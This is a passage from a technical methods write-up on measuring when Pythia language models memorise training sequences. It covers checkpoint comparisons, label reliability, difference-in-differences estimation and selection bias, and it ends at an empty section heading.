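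*Hubble* (2025) describes a suite of models trained with deliberately inserted texts. The log-likelihood of Wikipedia passages inserted 256 times rose while the model was still seeing copies, peaked after the last one and then declined. *Position* (2026) cites earlier work with a similar finding, that models gradually forget early data unless they see it again during training. A text that a model memorised and then lost is useful for comparing checkpoints, because the checkpoint that fails to recite it has had more training. General learning therefore can't explain why the earlier checkpoint did better (own inference).

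Loss is not always final. Borkar and colleagues saw forgotten addresses become extractable again when later training data overlapped with them.

### How many sequences Pythia-12B gained and lost

*Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* compared six intermediate checkpoints of Pythia-12B with the final model. Precision is the share of sequences memorised at a checkpoint that are still memorised at the end. Recall is the share of sequences memorised at the end that were already memorised at the checkpoint. For every 100 sequences memorised at the end, recall $R$ and precision $P$ give

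$$\text{already memorised} = 100R, \qquad \text{later lost} = \frac{100R}{P} - 100R, \qquad \text{still to come} = 100 - 100R$$

The steps and the last three columns below are own calculations. The published counts of sequences match checkpoints 20,000 steps apart.

| Sequences trained on | Step | Precision | Recall | Already memorised | Later lost | Still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 million | 23,000 | 0.918 | 0.500 | 50.0 | 4.5 | 50.0 |
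| 44 million | 43,000 | 0.915 | 0.575 | 57.5 | 5.3 | 42.5 |
| 65 million | 63,000 | 0.913 | 0.641 | 64.1 | 6.1 | 35.9 |
| 85 million | 83,000 | 0.911 | 0.711 | 71.1 | 6.9 | 28.9 |
| 105 million | 103,000 | 0.916 | 0.809 | 80.9 | 7.4 | 19.1 |
| 126 million | 123,000 | 0.943 | 0.916 | 91.6 | 5.5 | 8.4 |

These are the corrected figures. An earlier draft of the paper gave much higher recall because of an error in the analysis code. The deduplicated 12B model produced very similar numbers, with recall rising from 0.523 at the first checkpoint to 0.920 at the sixth.

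Between the last two checkpoints tested, the model gained 8.4 sequences and lost 5.5 for every 100 that it had memorised at the end. The total therefore grew by only about three, although nearly 14 sequences changed status. The losses seem too large to be permanent. The model lost 5.7% of the sequences it had memorised at the start of that interval. If it had permanently lost the same share in each of the six intervals, about 30% of the sequences memorised at step 23,000 would have been missing at the end, but only 8.2% were (own calculation). Either the early sequences were unusually unlikely to be lost, perhaps because they had many copies, or the model lost many sequences and later regained them.

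The meaning of the first row depends on which sequences the table covers. For the heat maps printed beside the table, the researchers say they looked only at the first 23 million sequences, the data their earliest checkpoint had trained on. The table compares the same checkpoints, so it probably covers the same sequences, though the paper does not confirm this. If the coverage is the same, the model had passed the recorded position of every sequence by step 23,000 but had not yet memorised half of those it would eventually memorise. A checkpoint saved before the model memorised a text would then often have been saved after the model had seen it.

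If the table instead covers all 146 million sequences, dating by recorded position fails in the other direction. At step 23,000, the model had reached only 16% of the recorded positions but could already recite half of the sequences it would have memorised by the end of training. Biderman and colleagues found that memorised sequences are spread almost evenly over the training order. At least 34 of every 100 memorised sequences (own calculation) would therefore have been recited before the model reached their recorded position, presumably because it had seen other copies.

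To settle which sequences the table covers, a researcher could draw 1,000 sequences with an index below 23 million that the final model recites, and test whether the checkpoint at step 23,000 has already memorised them. If about half are already memorised, with a sampling error of less than two percentage points, the table covers the first 23 million sequences.

### What a single exposure does

Huang and colleagues directly measured how much a model retains after training on a text once. They continued training the 2.8B and 6.9B models for 200 steps from step 80,000, with a new text in the first batch. Every ten steps, they prompted the model with pieces of the text and recorded the longest stretch it continued correctly. They did this for 16 texts published after the Pile was collected, and for versions of them with the tokens shuffled.

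The longest correct stretch peaked 25 to 100 steps after the exposure. Huang and colleagues attribute the delay to momentum in the optimiser, which spreads the effect of one batch over the following updates. At a batch size of 128, the 6.9B model peaked at 12 ± 3.7 tokens on the original texts, short of the 32 that count as memorised, and at 5 ± 1 tokens on shuffled texts. Larger batches led to shorter recitations of the original texts.

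Conditions for memorising were much worse in the real training run. The experiment used about twice the learning rate of the original run at that point, and sequences of 224 tokens instead of 2,048. A real Pythia batch contained about 73 times as many tokens as the largest batch in the experiment (own calculation). The optimiser also started without its accumulated state, and the new text was in the first batch. Huang and colleagues elsewhere avoid starting this way because it gives the first few batches too much influence. Some of the 12 tokens may also have been easy to guess, since the measure takes the best result over many prompts. Although the experiment used only 16 texts, its other conditions all made memorisation more likely, so the result is good evidence that one exposure rarely makes a model memorise an ordinary text.

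Memorisation usually builds up over several exposures, and the last may add no more than the others. The checkpoint just before the last exposure has already been trained on the text, so it is a control only for that final exposure. $M_a(x)$ is already above zero at that checkpoint, so the difference between it and the later checkpoint understates memorisation. A study should therefore report how many exposures came before the control checkpoint and how many fell between the two checkpoints.

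A checkpoint can also come too late to capture the peak effect of a single exposure. The sequence with index 30,000,000 was in batch 29,296, about 700 steps before the next checkpoint, and by then the effect has probably passed its peak. Only a tenth of sequences fall within the last 100 steps before a checkpoint, but that is still 102,400 per interval (own calculation). A study of single exposures should start with those.

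### How reliable the labels are

EleutherAI publishes lists of the sequences that each Pythia model memorised, but some of these labels are unreliable. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* reports that 10% to 20% of the labels it checked failed the repeat test mentioned earlier, although only a small fraction of the tokens differed.

Small numerical differences between machines are a plausible cause, because a single changed token breaks an exact match over 32 tokens. If a change of machine alters the top-ranked token at 0.3% to 0.7% of positions, independently of one another, about 10% to 20% of the sequences will fail the test (own calculation). The released weights may also have changed, at least for the 2.8B size. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* traced that size to two distinct training runs with similar names.

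The disagreement is large compared with the changes that a study of checkpoints tries to measure. If a researcher takes the label "memorised" from a published list and then tests other checkpoints on a different machine, 10 to 20 of every 100 texts might appear to have been lost even if the model had not changed. In Pythia-12B, 5.5 of every 100 were lost over the last 20,000 steps. The labels in a comparison should therefore all come from the same machine, numerical precision and version of the weights.

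Exact matching also tends to date memorisation late. In Pythia-1B, *Don't Forget!* found that top-token accuracy on the memorised sequences had passed 80% by step 10,000, nearly double that of the controls. Yet only about half of these sequences were fully extractable halfway through training. The gap arises partly because exact matching requires every token to be correct. If errors were independent, a text with 80% top-token accuracy would pass the exact test less than 0.1% of the time, one with 90% accuracy 3% of the time, and one with 98% accuracy 52% of the time (own calculation). Steady improvement in per-token accuracy can therefore look like a sudden change in whether a sequence counts as memorised.

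The sequences already had high top-token accuracy at step 10,000, so the date of the first exact match is a poor estimate of when the model learned them. That accuracy does not prove that they were partly memorised by then, because they were also easier than the controls.

The memorisation score is less strict than an exact match, but it depends heavily on where the first mistake is. A model that gets the third token wrong and never recovers scores 0.06, while one that first goes wrong at the thirtieth token scores at least 0.91. Both might have predicted 31 of the 32 tokens correctly when given the true text. Log-likelihood doesn't have this problem and changes smoothly, but it does not show whether the model can recite anything.

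One further number shows how secure a label is (own suggestion). At each position, take the log-probability of the right token minus that of its strongest rival, and keep the smallest of the 32 differences:

$$m(x) = \min_{33 \le i \le 64} \left[ \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) - \max_{v \ne x_i} \log p(v \mid x_{<i}) \right]$$

The text is memorised if $m(x)$ is above zero. A value close to zero means that a different machine, or a few more training steps, could reverse the label. This makes $m(x)$ more useful than log-likelihood for judging whether to trust the date, although log-likelihood better measures how much the model learned.

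### A labelling rule and what it costs

A single exact match is weak evidence that a model has memorised a text permanently. A workable rule is to date memorisation to the first of three consecutive regular checkpoints at which the model recites the text (own proposal). The control should be a clearly different checkpoint, such as the last of three consecutive checkpoints at which the right token ranks first in at most 24 of the 32 positions.

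Suppose that the text with index 30,000,000 also has copies at steps 4,100, 18,250 and 52,700. At checkpoints 50,000 to 52,000, the model ranks 24 tokens correctly. At checkpoint 53,000 it ranks 31 correctly, at 54,000 all 32, at 55,000 again 31, and from 56,000 onwards all 32. The first exact match is at 54,000, but the rule dates memorisation to 56,000 and uses 52,000 as the control. The control has had three exposures and the memorised checkpoint four. (The trajectory is invented.)

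The control needs a separate threshold because long runs also happen by chance. For example, a text might pass the exact test half the time because two tokens are nearly tied at one position. It would take 14 checkpoints on average to pass three times in a row, and Pythia has 143 regular checkpoints after step 0, so the text would look newly memorised at some point. But the model would rank about 31 of its tokens correctly throughout, so none of its checkpoints would qualify as a control.

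The rule also removes some memorised texts. The table shows what share of texts would pass at a given run of checkpoints if failures were independent (own calculations).

| Chance of failing at one checkpoint | One checkpoint | Three in a row | Five in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 77% |
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 59% |
| 20% | 80% | 51% | 33% |
| 50% (nearly tied) | 50% | 13% | 3% |

The assumed failure rate of 10% to 20% comes from the comparison with the published lists. Repeated tests on one machine may well be more consistent, and a text that fails at one checkpoint can still qualify a few checkpoints later, so requiring three checkpoints should exclude fewer texts than that rate implies. It also excludes texts first recited at the last two checkpoints, which would be fewer than 1 in 100 at the rate Pythia-12B gained sequences near the end of training.

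Pythia-12B memorised about 2.4 million sequences, of which about 1.2 million were not yet memorised at step 23,000. Requiring three consecutive checkpoints would leave between 610,000 and 870,000 of these. If the text also had to be rare, and only 6% were, as Huang and colleagues found for the 6.9B model, the 1.2 million would shrink to 72,000, or to between 37,000 and 52,000 with the three-checkpoint rule. Excluding texts that the model could reproduce before any exposure would reduce the number further.

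The condition on the control may be harder to meet. The average memorised sequence in *Don't Forget!* was above 24 correct tokens by step 10,000, so many texts will have no later checkpoint that qualifies. The researcher must then drop the text or use a much earlier control. An earlier control has had fewer exposures to the text, but general learning accounts for more of the difference.

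## Comparing checkpoints: separating memorisation from general learning

A researcher can measure how much a model improves between two checkpoints on trained texts and on untrained texts. Subtracting the improvement on untrained texts from the improvement on trained texts removes general learning and leaves memorisation. This works well if the researcher chooses texts by when the model trained on them, but less well if the researcher chooses them because the model began to recite them, which is the usual way to find a within-sequence pair.

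### How far apart the checkpoints should be

A wide interval yields more pairs. Over its last 20,000 training steps, Pythia-12B gained 8.4 memorised sequences for every 100 it had memorised at the end. It memorised 1.62% of all sequences, so the gain was about 1,360 per million, or 68 per million when averaged over each thousand steps (own calculation). At that rate, a researcher would have to test about 15 million sequences to collect 1,000 pairs from one thousand-step interval.

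A wide interval also includes more general learning, but how much depends on the stage of training. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, the loss on both the memorised texts and the controls flattened at around step 5,000. Ten thousand steps late in training may therefore include less general learning than one thousand steps near the start.

Narrow intervals have a different weakness. Some texts switch between recited and not recited because two tokens are nearly tied, and the number of these texts depends little on the width of the interval. Suppose that 50 texts per million switch for this reason and 68 per million are real gains for each thousand steps. Near-ties then make up 42% of the pairs from a thousand-step interval but only 4% of those from a 20,000-step interval. (The figure of 50 is invented.)

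The interval between checkpoints also determines which effect the comparison measures. Lesci and colleagues found that the average effect of an exposure levelled off after about 25,000 steps. Neighbouring checkpoints capture the effect soon after exposure, while widely spaced ones capture what remains later. Neighbouring checkpoints are better for a rare text with one exposure. If memorisation builds up over several exposures, the interval has to be wide enough to contain them, and the result depends more on how well the researcher subtracts general learning.

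### Deriving the difference-in-differences estimator

Lesci and colleagues estimate the average counterfactual memorisation of all texts that the model trained on at the same step. Let $G(x)$ be the exposure step of text $x$, and let $\mathbb{E}[\,\cdot \mid g]$ be an average over the texts with $G(x) = g$. The quantity for these texts, measured at checkpoint $c$, is

$$\tau_{g,c} = \mathbb{E}[Y_c(x;g) \mid g] - \mathbb{E}[Y_c(x;\infty) \mid g]$$

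The average of $Y_c(x; g)$ is observable, because the model did train on these texts at step $g$. The average of $Y_c(x; \infty)$, their log-likelihood if it had not, is not. But it can be written as a starting level plus a change:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_c(x;\infty) \mid g] = \mathbb{E}[Y_{g-1}(x;\infty) \mid g] + \mathbb{E}[Y_c(x;\infty) - Y_{g-1}(x;\infty) \mid g]$$

Each term on the right needs one assumption. The assumption for the starting level is that training on a text has no effect before it happens, which econometricians call no anticipation. For every checkpoint $c < g$,

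$$\mathbb{E}[Y_c(x; g) \mid G(x) = g] = \mathbb{E}[Y_c(x; \infty) \mid G(x) = g]$$

The observed log-likelihood just before the exposure can then stand in for the starting level.

The assumption for the change is parallel trends: without training on them, the texts would have improved by the same average amount as the untrained texts did. For all checkpoints $c, c' \ge g-1$,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_c(x;\infty) - Y_{c'}(x;\infty) \mid G(x) = g] = \mathbb{E}[Y_c(x;\infty) - Y_{c'}(x;\infty) \mid G(x) = \infty]$$

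Here $G(x) = \infty$ marks texts that the model never trains on. The two groups may start at different levels, and the assumption covers only the period from the last checkpoint before the exposure onwards. Putting both substitutions into the definition gives the estimator, where a bar means an average over the sampled texts:

$$\hat{\tau}_{g,c} = \left[\bar{Y}_c(g) - \bar{Y}_{g-1}(g)\right] - \left[\bar{Y}_c(\infty) - \bar{Y}_{g-1}(\infty)\right]$$

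In the following invented example, the values are average log-likelihoods in nats per token.

| | Step 30,000 | Step 31,000 | Step 41,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts exposed between steps 30,000 and 31,000 | −2.40 | −2.33 | −2.30 |
| Untrained texts | −2.46 | −2.44 | −2.39 |

By step 31,000 the exposed texts have gained 0.07 nats per token and the untrained texts 0.02, so the memorisation estimate is 0.05. Over 32 tokens that is 1.6 nats, which makes the true continuation about five times as probable. By step 41,000 the gains are 0.10 and 0.07, and the estimate has fallen to 0.03. The model has lost some of its memorisation, but we can't detect this without the untrained texts because its predictions on the exposed texts have improved.

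The assumption of no effect before exposure requires that the model has not already trained on the same text in another sequence. A model cannot learn from data it has not reached, but it may have trained on an earlier copy. In that case, the estimate covers only what the later exposure added.

The parallel trends assumption is plausible for Pythia's training sequences because they appeared in shuffled order, but it is less certain for the untrained texts. Lesci and colleagues took these from the Pile's validation set, which Pythia's developers confirmed they had not used for training. Unlike the training data, that set was not deduplicated, so its mix of texts may differ. Some of its texts may also have copies in the training data, which would raise the untrained trend and lower the memorisation estimate (own inference).

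Subtracting the earlier measurement also reduces noise. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of log-likelihood across texts, $\rho$ the correlation between a text's values at the two checkpoints, and $n_g$ and $n_\infty$ the numbers of exposed and untrained texts, then

$$\text{Var}(\text{plain difference}) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_g} + \frac{1}{n_\infty}\right), \qquad \text{Var}(\hat{\tau}_{g,c}) = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho)\left(\frac{1}{n_g} + \frac{1}{n_\infty}\right)$$

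This simplifies Lesci and colleagues' result by using one $\rho$ for both groups. The difference-in-differences is more precise than the plain difference whenever $\rho$ exceeds 0.5. With 100 exposed and 2,000 untrained texts, a standard deviation of 0.5 nats per token and a correlation of 0.99 (both assumed), the standard error is 0.051 for the plain difference and 0.007 for the difference-in-differences (own calculation). The difference-in-differences would therefore clearly detect an effect of 0.05 nats per token, which is smaller than the plain difference's standard error.

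### The Pythia panel

Lesci and colleagues applied the estimator to six sizes of the deduplicated Pythia models, from 70M to 12B. Because checkpoints are a thousand steps apart, they treated all sequences between two neighbouring checkpoints as if the model had trained on them at the same time. They drew ten batches from each window between checkpoints, and ten sequences from each batch. They report 14,300 training sequences, 2,000 validation sequences and 96 checkpoints, from step 0 to step 95,000.

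The 14,300 sequences come from 143 windows of 100 sequences each, which cover all of training. Only 95 windows lie within the 96 checkpoints, so the main results should rest on 9,500 training sequences (own calculation). The rest belong to the second pass, which Lesci and colleagues analyse in an appendix.

Because sequences are grouped by window, the estimates "immediately after exposure" cover sequences the model trained on between one and almost a thousand steps before the checkpoint, about 500 on average. The effect of a single exposure seems to peak within 100 steps, so the estimates for the first checkpoint already include some fading (own inference).

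The panel has 95 windows, each with an estimate at every checkpoint from the end of the window onwards, which makes 4,560 estimates for each model. If each were tested separately at the 5% level, about 228 would look significant by chance (own calculation). Lesci and colleagues therefore used a bootstrap that gives intervals that are valid for all the estimates together.

The effects are small. The scale ends at about 0.1 in the plot of estimates just after exposure and at about 0.05 in the plot for later checkpoints. The units are probably nats per token, because an effect of 0.1 nats over a whole sequence of about 2,000 tokens would be too small to detect with 100 sequences (own inference). Larger models had larger and longer-lasting effects, and the 70M model had none that persisted. The effects also varied with a text's position in training and with the learning rate. Most plots omit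 non-significant estimates, so a gap can mean either no effect or an imprecise estimate.

### Why the estimate holds for groups and not for single sequences

Parallel trends is an assumption about averages. Between two checkpoints, the model improves more on some untrained texts than on others, and nobody can observe how much it would have improved on a particular text without training on it. With the values assumed above, the change in a single untrained text has a standard deviation of 0.07 nats per token, which is larger than the effect of 0.05. Averaging over 100 texts reduces the standard deviation to 0.007 (own calculation).

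Estimating the effect for one text requires training models with and without it. *TRAP* (2026), a paper on the memorisation of private data, notes that one pair of such models gives an unbiased estimate, but that averaging out the randomness of training takes many models. Lesci and colleagues add that an average over many training runs describes the architecture rather than a particular model.

A text that the model has begun to recite may improve by more than a nat per token, which would stand out even against the variation between single texts. But a text can improve more than all 2,000 untrained texts without having been memorised. An ordinary text would do so with a probability of one in 2,001, so a researcher who searches all 1,024,000 sequences in a thousand-step window would find about 512 that pass by chance rather than because of exposure (own calculation).

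### What goes wrong when pairs are picked because they became memorised

Shuffling assigns exposures at random, but if researchers keep only the texts that the model recited at the second checkpoint and not at the first, they are selecting by outcome. The selected texts are no longer a random sample of the exposed ones, so the trend they would have shown without exposure may differ from that of ordinary untrained texts.

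One consequence is regression to the mean. Suppose that training on a text has no effect at all, and that a text's log-likelihood over 32 tokens fluctuates around a fixed level with a standard deviation of 2 nats. A researcher then keeps the 1% of texts that rose most between two checkpoints. On average these rose by 7.5 nats. The average untrained text did not change, so the estimator attributes all 7.5 nats to memorisation. In reality the selected texts were 3.8 nats below their usual level at the first checkpoint and 3.8 above it at the second. (The example and calculation are own.)

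Labour economists know the first half of this pattern as Ashenfelter's dip. Workers often enrol in job training after a bad year, and their earnings would have recovered anyway. Zhang (2026), in *Causal Inference under Dynamic Selection and Latent Heterogeneity*, shows that this recovery makes a difference-in-differences estimate of the training's benefit too high. *Selection and parallel trends* (2022) describes the case where workers enrol if their earnings fall below a fixed threshold. The rule proposed above, that a control checkpoint must get at most 24 of 32 tokens right, is the same kind of threshold.

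The problem is hard to avoid when the outcome is yes-or-no, as recitation is. *Parallel Trends and Dynamic Choices* (2022) finds that when the earlier outcome alone decides who receives a treatment, parallel trends holds only if untreated outcomes never change. If no selected text is recited at the first checkpoint, the number recited in that group can only stay at zero or rise, while texts in the untrained group can also stop being recited.

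The severity of the problem depends on whether fluctuations last. Shahn (2022), in *When Do Outcome-Driven Treatments Break Parallel Trends?*, simulated 10 million subjects whose earlier outcomes influenced when their treatment began. The parallel trends assumption failed whenever outcomes fluctuated around an underlying level. When outcomes followed a random walk, in which every change is permanent, the assumption held if the comparison group was everyone not yet treated, but failed if the group was only those never treated, because that selects subjects by what happened later.

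A text's log-likelihood probably lies between these extremes, since part of each change stays in the weights and part disappears with the next few batches. To estimate how much stays, we can use texts the model hasn't trained on and measure the correlation between their changes over two successive intervals. The correlation is −0.5 if all fluctuations are temporary and independent, and zero in a random walk (own suggestion).

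Selecting by outcome also favours texts that were improving faster anyway. In an invented example, 10% of texts are of a kind the model is currently learning quickly, and they gain 6 nats without exposure, while the rest gain 1. If the model comes to recite 8% of the fast group and 1% of the rest, the fast group makes up 47% of the selected texts. The selected texts would then gain an average of 3.4 nats without exposure, compared with 1.5 for all texts, so the estimate would be 1.9 nats too high. Unlike temporary fluctuations, this error does not disappear at the next checkpoint.

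*Don't Forget!* provides an example of different trends in the early gap between recollected texts and controls. A difference-in-differences estimate for the first 1,000 steps would have shown an effect of training on the recollected texts, even though the model had trained on almost none of them by then (own inference).

### Selecting texts by exposure

The most reliable remedy is to choose texts by when the model trained on them, regardless of whether they became memorised. The shuffle then determines which texts are in the group, so the parallel trends assumption follows. But the group will contain hardly any newly recited texts. At a rate of 68 per million, a sample of 100 texts has less than a 1% chance of containing one.

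A researcher can narrow the group using information from before the exposure. For example, the sample could include only texts that have at most five copies and in which the model already ranks 24 of 32 tokens correctly at the earlier checkpoint. Half of these texts would have an exposure in the next window. The texts may return towards their usual level, but this change will be the same size with or without an exposure (own suggestion).

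Texts that the model will train on later can serve as the unexposed half, and they come from the same deduplicated corpus. The researcher must not choose controls on the grounds that the final model cannot recite them. That would select on later outcomes, as using the never-treated group does in Shahn's simulations, and would probably pick texts on which the model improves more slowly.

Comparing the groups before the exposure checks the setup. Because only the shuffle separates them, their average log-likelihood and its recent change should agree within sampling error. If the exposed texts already have a higher average log-likelihood, the conversion from index to step may be wrong, the model may have trained on earlier copies, or the controls may come from a differently processed corpus.

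### Selecting on one span and measuring on another

Some studies need texts that became memorised, for instance to examine how the network recites them. The researcher can then choose texts by their improvement on tokens 33 to 48 and measure the effect on tokens 49 to 64, always giving the model the true preceding text. If the improvement on tokens 33 to 48 was a chance fluctuation in a few tokens, it will not recur on tokens 49 to 64. The researcher cannot also select texts by the full 32-token test, because it includes the tokens reserved for measurement.

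Selecting texts on one span and measuring them on another removes only fluctuations that differ between the spans. A checkpoint saved soon after several batches rich in source code may be temporarily better at every token of a program, and a text of a kind the model is learning quickly gains on both spans. Applying the same selection to untrained texts helps with both problems. Suppose exposed and untrained texts both gained 6 nats on the selection span, but on the measurement span the exposed texts gained 4 and the untrained ones 3. Only 1 nat can then be credited to exposure. This comparison should underestimate the effect of exposure, because untrained texts need larger chance fluctuations or faster general learning to reach the same gain on the selection span (own inference).

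The check fails if the gain on the measurement span is close to zero, or no larger than the gain for the selected untrained texts. A gain close to zero can also mean that the model memorised a phrase ending at token 48, so it is worth reading some of the texts.

### Choosing untrained texts with the same earlier loss curve

Another remedy is to pair each memorised text with one the model was not trained on that had the same log-likelihood before the exposure. This addresses different rates of improvement but can introduce bias. *Benefits and costs of matching prior to a Difference in Differences analysis* (2022) derives formulas for the bias and shows that matching on the earlier outcome distorts the estimate when parallel trends already held. Zeldow and Hatfield (2021), in *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies*, also warn that such matching reduces bias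 in some settings and creates it in others.

The cause is again regression to the mean. Suppose that memorised texts average −50 nats before exposure and untrained texts −70, and that 90% of the variation within each group is stable. A researcher pairs a memorised text with an untrained one, both at −60. The memorised text was unusually low for its group and tends to rise to −59, while the untrained text was unusually high and tends to fall to −61. The comparison therefore shows a spurious effect of 2 nats. If fluctuations are independent across checkpoints, matching on the average of ten checkpoints reduces this error to about 0.2 nats (own calculation).

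Zhang takes a similar approach to economic data, comparing long histories because temporary disturbances fade while lasting differences between people affect the whole record. Pythia's regular checkpoints provide such a history for texts the model first trains on late in training. Matching must use only checkpoints from before that first exposure, because later ones already reflect memorisation.

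After matching, the two loss curves will agree before the exposure whether or not the method has worked. *Difference-in-differences and matching on outcomes* (2019) found that a test for parallel trends on the matched sample does not reliably distinguish success from failure, and recommends reporting the estimate with and without matching. A better test is to leave some of the checkpoints before the exposure out of the matching (own suggestion). For an exposure at step 29,300, if the curves are matched on steps 20,000 to 27,000 but separate at 28,000 and 29,000, the matching has failed. A large difference between the matched and unmatched estimates is also a warning, though it does not show which of the two is wrong.

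### Placebo windows

A placebo test runs the same analysis on a window in which the model did not train on the texts. The true effect is then zero, so any estimate clearly different from zero must come from something else.

For a text first seen at step 30,300, a researcher could run a placebo comparison between checkpoints 26,000 and 28,000. If the selected texts improve more than the untrained ones between these checkpoints, they were already improving faster before exposure. The placebo window should end before checkpoint 30,000, which is the control for the real comparison. The researcher chose the texts partly because their values at that checkpoint were low, so a placebo window ending there can show a fall that hides a steeper trend.

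This version tests the trend but not the selection. To test the selection, the researcher can apply the whole procedure to texts with no exposure in the real window and count how many go from not recited to recited (own suggestion). If 68 per million exposed texts and 20 per million unexposed texts do so, about 29% of the pairs would have appeared without an exposure. If the two rates are about equal, the pairs contain no evidence of memorisation. This is probably the most useful test for within-sequence pairs, because it covers near-ties, temporary fluctuations and fast-improving kinds of text. It requires a thorough search for copies, since an exposed text would be counted as unexposed if its copy were missed.

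*Structural Nested Mean Models Under Parallel Trends Assumptions* (2022) notes that passing a placebo test is weaker evidence than failing one, and that the test is useless if the analysis conditions on past changes, because its result is then zero by construction. The same problem arises when texts are matched on the earlier checkpoints used in the placebo test.

Tests on small samples often miss unequal trends. In simulations with 1,000 units, *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) found that a test detected a difference in trend of 0.05 standard deviations per period only 63% of the time. Keeping only the analyses that passed also increased the rate of false positives. An analysis with unequal trends passes when noise hides the difference, and the same noise then distorts the estimate. Texts are easier to collect than data on patients or counties, so a study of Pythia can run its placebo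 test on tens of thousands of them. It should report the size of the placebo estimate and its interval, not just that the test passed.

### Plotting the effect by time since exposure

Pairs from different windows can share one plot if the horizontal axis shows steps since exposure. The vertical axis shows the difference-in-differences relative to the last checkpoint before exposure. If exposure caused the improvement, the curve stays near zero before exposure, jumps at the first checkpoint afterwards, and then declines or levels off.

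Departures from this shape point to different problems (own interpretation):

| Shape of the curve | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Steady rise that begins before the exposure | Faster-improving texts or missed copies |
| Fall just before the exposure, then recovery | Selection of texts with temporarily low values |
| Jump before the recorded exposure | Wrong data order or a missed copy |
| Jump that disappears by the next checkpoint | Selection of temporarily high values, or rapid forgetting |

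The last case is the hardest to interpret because real memorisation can also fade quickly. If texts chosen by exposure alone show the same jump and fall, the cause is forgetting.

*Revisiting Event Study Designs* (2021) recommends testing for trends before treatment using only untreated observations, so that the treatment effect cannot influence the test. For Pythia, this means fitting the pre-exposure trend without any checkpoints from after an exposure.

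Even if the left-hand side of the plot is flat, the right-hand side can be misleading because fewer windows contribute to it. In a panel that ends at step 95,000, a researcher can observe an effect 25,000 steps after exposure for 70 of the 95 windows, but an effect 75,000 steps after exposure for only the first 20 (own calculation). The average may change simply because the later windows drop out. A researcher can avoid this by using the same windows for the whole curve, but the plot will be shorter.

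### Why log-likelihood and exact match can give different answers

Log-likelihood sums the log-probabilities of all 32 tokens, while an exact match fails if any one of them is wrong. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) notes that a continuation can have a low probability even if every token in it has a high one. If all 32 tokens have a probability of 0.9, the log-likelihood is −3.4 and the model recites the text. If 31 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the last has 0.4, while another candidate for that position has 0.5, the log-likelihood is higher, at −1.2, but the exact match fails (own calculation).

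The two measures can therefore disagree about the effect of training. Take the margin $m(x)$ defined above, which is positive if the model recites the text, and suppose that exposure has no effect. All the exposed texts start at −0.2 and all the untrained ones at −1.0, and general learning raises every margin by 0.3. The exposed texts end at 0.1 and the untrained ones at −0.7. If log-likelihood also rises equally in both groups, its difference-in-differences is zero. But the exact-match rate rises from 0% to 100% in the exposed group and stays at 0% in the untrained group, so its difference-in-differences is 100 percentage points. Conversely, exposure may raise the log-likelihood of every exposed text without making the model recite any of them.

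These disagreements reflect a general problem. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) proves that parallel trends holds on every strictly increasing scale only if a similar condition holds for the entire distribution of untreated outcomes. Here, the share of texts above any given value would have to change by the same amount in both groups. Random assignment ensures this, but the review *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) considers it unlikely in most other settings. A study that selects texts by exposure can therefore use either measure, though the two answer different questions. A study that selects newly recited texts may satisfy parallel trends on one measure and violate it on the other.

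Log-likelihood also has an upper limit of zero, so a text that starts at −1 can gain at most 1 nat, however often the model trains on it. Untrained texts that start much lower have more room to improve, and subtracting their gain can make the memorisation effect look negative. The comparison should use trained and untrained texts with similar starting values or, better, texts assigned to the two groups by the shuffle.

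Log-likelihood remains the better main outcome for measuring how much the model learned, while the share of texts recited is useful for the practical question of whether the model reproduces them. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) offers an intermediate measure, which counts a continuation as extracted if it is within a set distance of the true text. If log-likelihood and near-exact matches both rise after exposure while exact matches do not, the model has probably learned most of the text but still gets a few tokens wrong. If only exact matches rise, the texts were probably already close to the threshold, and the placebo count of unexposed texts should rise similarly.

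## Comparing model sizes: sequences that one model memorises and another does not

Most of the text that Pythia-12B recites appears many times in the corpus, so no useful checkpoint predates the first exposure to it. A smaller model can then serve as the control. If Pythia-12B recites a passage at the end of training and Pythia-6.9B does not, both models were still exposed to the same passage at the same points in training. The models differ in size and in everything else that EleutherAI changed along with size.

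### Sorting sequences into a two-by-two table

The procedure needs no exposure dates. A researcher draws a random sample of training sequences, scores each one in the final checkpoint of both models on the same machine, and sorts the sequences into four groups. From the rates in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, a sample of one million sequences should divide roughly as follows (own calculation):

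| | 12B memorised it | 12B did not |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9B memorised it | 12,900 | 1,700 |
| 6.9B did not | 3,300 | 982,100 |

The researcher keeps only the discordant pairs, which are the 3,300 and the 1,700. A forward pair is a text that only the larger model memorised, and a reverse pair is one that only the smaller model memorised.

Suppose a text appears in the training data at steps 4,100, 18,250 and 52,700. Both models trained on it at those steps, in batches with the same other sequences, and then trained for another 90,300 steps. Two checkpoints of one model can never match in this way, because the later one has always had more training. The 2.8B model may not match the other sizes, since Lesci and colleagues left it out over doubts about its data order.

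The drawback is that the control has trained on the text too. In the terms of the earlier decomposition, with $L$ for the larger and $S$ for the smaller model,

$$Y_L(x) - Y_S(x) = [G_L - G_S] + [K_L(x) - K_S(x)] + [M_L(x) - M_S(x)]$$

The last bracket includes only the extra memorisation in the larger model, rather than the whole effect of training on the text. If memorisation raises the text's log-probability by 50 nats in the larger model and 40 in the smaller, the text can still count as a discordant pair, even though the smaller model, which is the control, has memorised most of it.

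A control model may also fail to recite a sequence only because the prompt is short. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-Neo, an older EleutherAI family also trained on the Pile. The 6B model recited 33% of the test sequences after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% after 450. The standard Pythia test starts at the beginning of a sequence, so there is no earlier text to add to the prompt. A researcher can instead take passages from the middle of sequences, prompt the smaller model with the preceding 32, 100 and 400 tokens, and keep the pair only if that model fails at all three lengths (own suggestion).

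### Near and distant sizes

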